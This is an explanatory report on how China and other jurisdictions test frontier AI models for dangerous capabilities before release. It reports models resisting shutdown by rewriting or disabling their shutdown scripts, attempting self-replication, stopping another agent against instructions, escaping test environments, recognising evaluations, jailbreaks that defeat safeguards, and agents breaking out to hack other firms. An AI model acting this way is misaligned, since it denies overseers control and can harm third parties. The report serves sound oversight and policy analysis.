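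In Fudan's first experiment, the model's files were already on the machine and the copy never had to leave it. A model escaping from a developer would also have to get its files past the developer's security, find computers powerful enough to run them, and keep them running after people noticed. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers more of these steps. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new computers and keep their access. AISI says that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try without being told to.

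Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has studied whether models would try to copy themselves. Its 2025 paper, *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, describes two scenarios, according to a summary by AI Safety in China. In one, a surge in demand gave the model a reason to copy itself. In the other, the researchers reduced the resources it was running on. They recorded separately whether each model decided it had to act, formed an intention to replicate, made a copy, and checked that the copy had achieved its purpose. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication".

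Any of these results would be hard to use as a reason to refuse a model. Alibaba had published Qwen 2.5 three months before Fudan reported its findings, so officials could no longer have recalled the weights. They probably had no good reason to recall them either. There is no known case of Qwen 2.5 spreading by itself, and Concordia AI found in 2026 that a much more capable DeepSeek model still had only limited ability to replicate. If the CAC had used Fudan's experiment as a release test, it would probably have blocked a fairly harmless model.

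The Straits Times reports that in August 2026, after Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3, AISI found that the model could get around the restrictions of its test environment.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitor, which tracks models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its risk index combines what a model can do with how safely it behaves, so a very capable model can have a low index if its safeguards work.

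*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports the first results, from 2025. Over the previous year, the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 50% in loss of control, 38% in biology, 31% in cyberattacks and 17% in chemistry. Because this measure tracks the worst model so far, it can never fall and is a poor guide to the typical model. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in all four areas. Those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell, at least in cyberattacks.

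The 2026 results look worse for loss of control. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Part of that increase may come from the new version, since changing the tests or the scoring can change an index even if the models stay the same.

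### The DeepSeek tests

The most detailed public test of a Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, published in late November 2026. DeepSeek paid for it, but agreed the fee in advance and had no right to review, change or block the findings. Concordia AI compared the August version of V4 Pro with the April version, two other Chinese models (GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It used the model through a programming interface, as a customer would, and tested it with and without the extra filters, or guardrails, that a provider adds around a model.

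| Risk area | What Concordia AI found in V4 Pro |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks, and may help with laboratory troubleshooting and with interpreting DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but does not match the strongest models tested |
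| Harmful manipulation | Makes covert attempts that are easier to spot than its predecessor's |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to replicate, improve itself or act covertly for long, but sometimes resists shutdown |

The biology result is worrying but hard to interpret. A benchmark shows that the model can answer questions better than some people, but it does not measure how much the model would help someone cause harm.

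In 40% of the relevant cases tested without guardrails, the model rewrote the script meant to shut it down. With guardrails, it did so in 12%.

Another Beijing group, Fangcun AI, got a similar figure for a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. The group's core members come from Tsinghua University, and it took no money from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun ran 34 evaluations in October. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions forbade interfering with that agent.

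Fangcun's researchers think the model put finishing its task ahead of caution. This is less alarming than a wish to survive, and it suggests that clear instructions can solve much of the problem. But users will not always think to tell an agent that it may be switched off.

Officials could detect behaviour this common with very little testing. If the model rewrites the script in 40% of trials, the chance of seeing no incident in six trials is 0.6^6, or about 5%. At a rate of 12%, they would need 24 trials to make the chance of missing it that low. Testers could find this behaviour in an afternoon, while a rare biological fault might take hundreds of questions to find. However, they would need more than an ordinary chatbot account. They would have to give the model software tools, a task and a practice computer with a shutdown script on it, and nothing published about the filing mentions such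 a test.

They would also have to decide what the result meant. Concordia AI concluded that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open models in all five areas. The release policy that DeepSeek published a week later would seem to place such a model at the lowest of its three levels. One official could reasonably clear the model because it is too weak to do much damage, while another could reasonably hold it back because nobody should release an agent that rewrites its own off switch.

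Deliberate attacks on the safeguards make the decision harder still. When testers adapted their attacks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American research group FAR.AI had also called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle. An open model's weights come without guardrails, so the results without them matter more.

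### Models that notice the test

Concordia AI and Fangcun warned that the DeepSeek models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Chinese models hardly ever did this until early 2026. Within a few months they were doing it almost as often as American ones, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026). In one test, V4 Pro wrote while working through a problem that the scenario was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to a laboratory, Neo Research, and also names Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

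A model that picks up signs of a test may behave better than usual, which would make the 40% figure too low, or it may respond as if the scenario were fiction and play a rebellious machine, which would make the figure too high. Concordia AI searched its logs for refusals, shortcuts and signs of test awareness, and advised particular caution about the shutdown results.

The CAC's testers would face the same problem with fewer ways to deal with it. A list of questions sent through a test account looks a lot like a test. Using tasks that resemble ordinary work would help, as would reading the model's reasoning where the provider shows it. Researchers can learn more by examining a model's internal workings, but they need the weights to do this, and submitting weights is not part of the known filing procedure.

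### What developers publish

Chinese developers rarely publish test results of their own. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the count came out as follows:

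- 31 releases, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that matched a specific model.
- Nine of those 31, or 1.1% of all the releases, had the result at or before launch.
- 813 releases had no safety disclosure at all.

That leaves 13 releases with some kind of safety disclosure but no result for the specific model.

The count covers only published results, and companies could have tested many more models privately. Even a developer among the 813 may have given its provincial office detailed results in its self-assessment report, which the CAC does not publish. The count also treats a small early model the same as a flagship, and it starts two years before the Interim Measures existed.

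This offers only limited reassurance, because a self-assessment can meet the filing standard without covering pathogens or self-replication. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in the tests. In an article in *Science*, a group of Chinese experts, including staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek, urged the country's developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of their most advanced systems.

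Some companies have started to do this. Stan reports that Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release in November. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI developers, had singled out Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers.

### Who could test models for the state

China has no single public body whose job is to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Several organisations could do part of the work.

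| Organisation | Relevant work | Known access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| CAC and its provincial offices | Test services during the filing, mostly for content | Yes, through test accounts |
| TC260's AI safety working group | Discusses and prepares standards | None |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | Is building a safety benchmark for the industry ministry | None |
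| CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank | Tests models that companies enter | Unclear |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Researches self-replication, deception and other frontier risks | None |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Represents China abroad and advises the government | None |

TC260's group has the closest formal tie to the CAC, but it meets to discuss standards and is not known to test anything itself.

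The industry ministry's new benchmark will probably be a harder test than the filing standard, but only of the same content risks. In July 2026 the research centre began recruiting companies and experts to help build it. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, lists six things it will measure: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. It will include stress tests and attempts to jailbreak models, which the filing standard does not require. But it will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the filing standard, so the two lists are probably the same.

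CAICT has more practical experience. In July 2025 it released an assessment of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It has also found one Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. However, CAICT anonymises most of its results, and its tests are voluntary. Companies that pass receive a certificate, but a developer worried about its model can go without one.

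Shanghai AI Laboratory has done the most relevant research. Besides self-replication, it has tested whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, whether they manipulate, deceive or collude, and whether they can do AI research without human control. It sorts the results into green, yellow and red zones, and red means the developer should suspend the model. No model reached the red zone in the first round in 2025. The laboratory cannot force a developer to suspend a model, but the CAC could in theory adopt these zones as thresholds.

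The Carnegie Endowment found in June 2025 that the China AI Safety and Development Association was a network of existing institutions and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently, though it is sometimes described as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but their exact relationship with the government was unclear. The association would need another organisation's test results before it could warn about a model, but its warning might well reach senior officials because its members include influential experts such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

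Different organisations therefore have the access and the expertise. Concordia AI and Fangcun tested DeepSeek's models through interfaces, and both published their results after release. By the time Fangcun published, the model it tested was already heavily used, having processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on one platform in its first week. Tencent let outside firms test Hy4 early, but it chose the firms and could presumably have released the model whatever they found. State institutes may have unannounced arrangements with developers.

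Officials also depend on what developers choose to tell them. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who led the drafting of one of the model AI laws, told an interviewer that China does not require regular red teaming of frontier models. According to ChinAI, she said regulation depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

TC260's September 2025 guidelines on AI emergencies give companies a way to make such reports. They sort incidents into four levels of severity, ask companies to notify regulators of significant ones, and list suspending or retraining a model among the responses. AI Safety in China notes that the guidelines cover leaked data, attacks on models and harmful content, including hacking techniques, but do not mention loss of control. The guidelines apply mainly after something has gone wrong, which may be too late for a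 model with published weights.

### Who can stop a release in the United States and the EU?

The American counterpart to these testers is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and cannot block a release.

Even so, the American government held back models over their capabilities in 2026. It asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed what the model could do, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. No similar Chinese case is documented, although the CAC has a much more regular way to keep a service offline.

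The American approach depends heavily on political will and on developers' cooperation. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August but did not publish it. American companies may therefore have to guess what officials want, much as Chinese ones do. The Frontier Act, a bill introduced in July, would give the government a formal power to suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Unlike the Interim Measures, the bill would cover models still in development.

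The EU has the clearest written duties. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer does not need the Commission's permission to launch, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to examine a model itself and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

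The Commission can stop a dangerous model, but probably only after its release, which is too late if the model's weights have been published. The CAC can act earlier, but only against services offered to the public in China.

European rules also apply to Chinese developers that offer models in the EU. The EU's code of practice covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, a list very close to the one Concordia AI used to test DeepSeek. DeepSeek may have paid for that test partly because of the EU rules. If so, those rules are doing more than the CAC's filing process to make Chinese companies test for loss of control.

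### How much is early access worth?

The main argument for the Chinese system is that a company cannot easily avoid it. An American developer can decline to work with CAISI, but a Chinese company that wants to offer the public a chatbot has to let officials test it. With Guangdong's two kinds of test account, officials can already make roughly the same comparison that Concordia AI made between V4 Pro with and without guardrails. The CAC could add a few capability tests to this procedure much more easily than another government could create a right of access.

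Repeated testing also helps. Concordia AI found the August version of V4 Pro much safer than the April one, so developers can evidently make a model safer within a few months. A regulator that had found the problem in April could have made the company fix it before launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives this argument some support. Its reviewers thought that China's rules on labelling and incident reporting, together with its voluntary standards, gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some measures.

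The CAC's reviewers, who check answers about Xi Jinping, do not know how to test whether a model gives dangerous help with pathogens. This is probably the easiest problem to solve, since the CAC could hire Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT or Concordia AI to run those tests.

Setting thresholds is harder, as the V4 Pro report shows. Hiring better testers would give officials more accurate results, but they would still have to decide how much shutdown resistance or biological knowledge is too much. They could borrow the red lines that the Shanghai laboratory and DeepSeek use, but DeepSeek relies partly on expert judgment, and a provincial office under pressure to finish a filing in two months may not want to argue with the developer's experts.

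The officials' incentives are the most serious problem. A tester who clears a chatbot that insults the leadership can expect trouble within days, but may never hear about a missed ability to help with biological weapons. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese authorities were still focused mainly on information security and content, and that frontier laboratories generally treated safety as compliance. If so, the laboratories will mostly test for what the CAC requires.

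Several people told Asia Society that American chip restrictions also left Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests. This shortage may limit large studies, but it hardly justifies skipping a shutdown test that takes a few dozen trials.

Asia Society expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and considered efforts to stop people misusing AI for hacking or for biological and chemical attacks more promising. Early access is also most useful against such misuse. Officials would be less likely to catch a model that behaves well in a short test but badly during a week of unsupervised work.

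Specialised biological models with few users might escape review altogether, because it is required only for services that could influence public opinion. In a 2025 study covered by AI Safety in China, researchers from Peking University and elsewhere tested AI systems that design proteins and got past the systems' safety filters in up to 70% of attempts.

A model can also be dangerous before its public launch. Hiscott and colleagues report that in 2026 AI agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. A Chinese developer could have the same kind of accident months before it applied for a filing.
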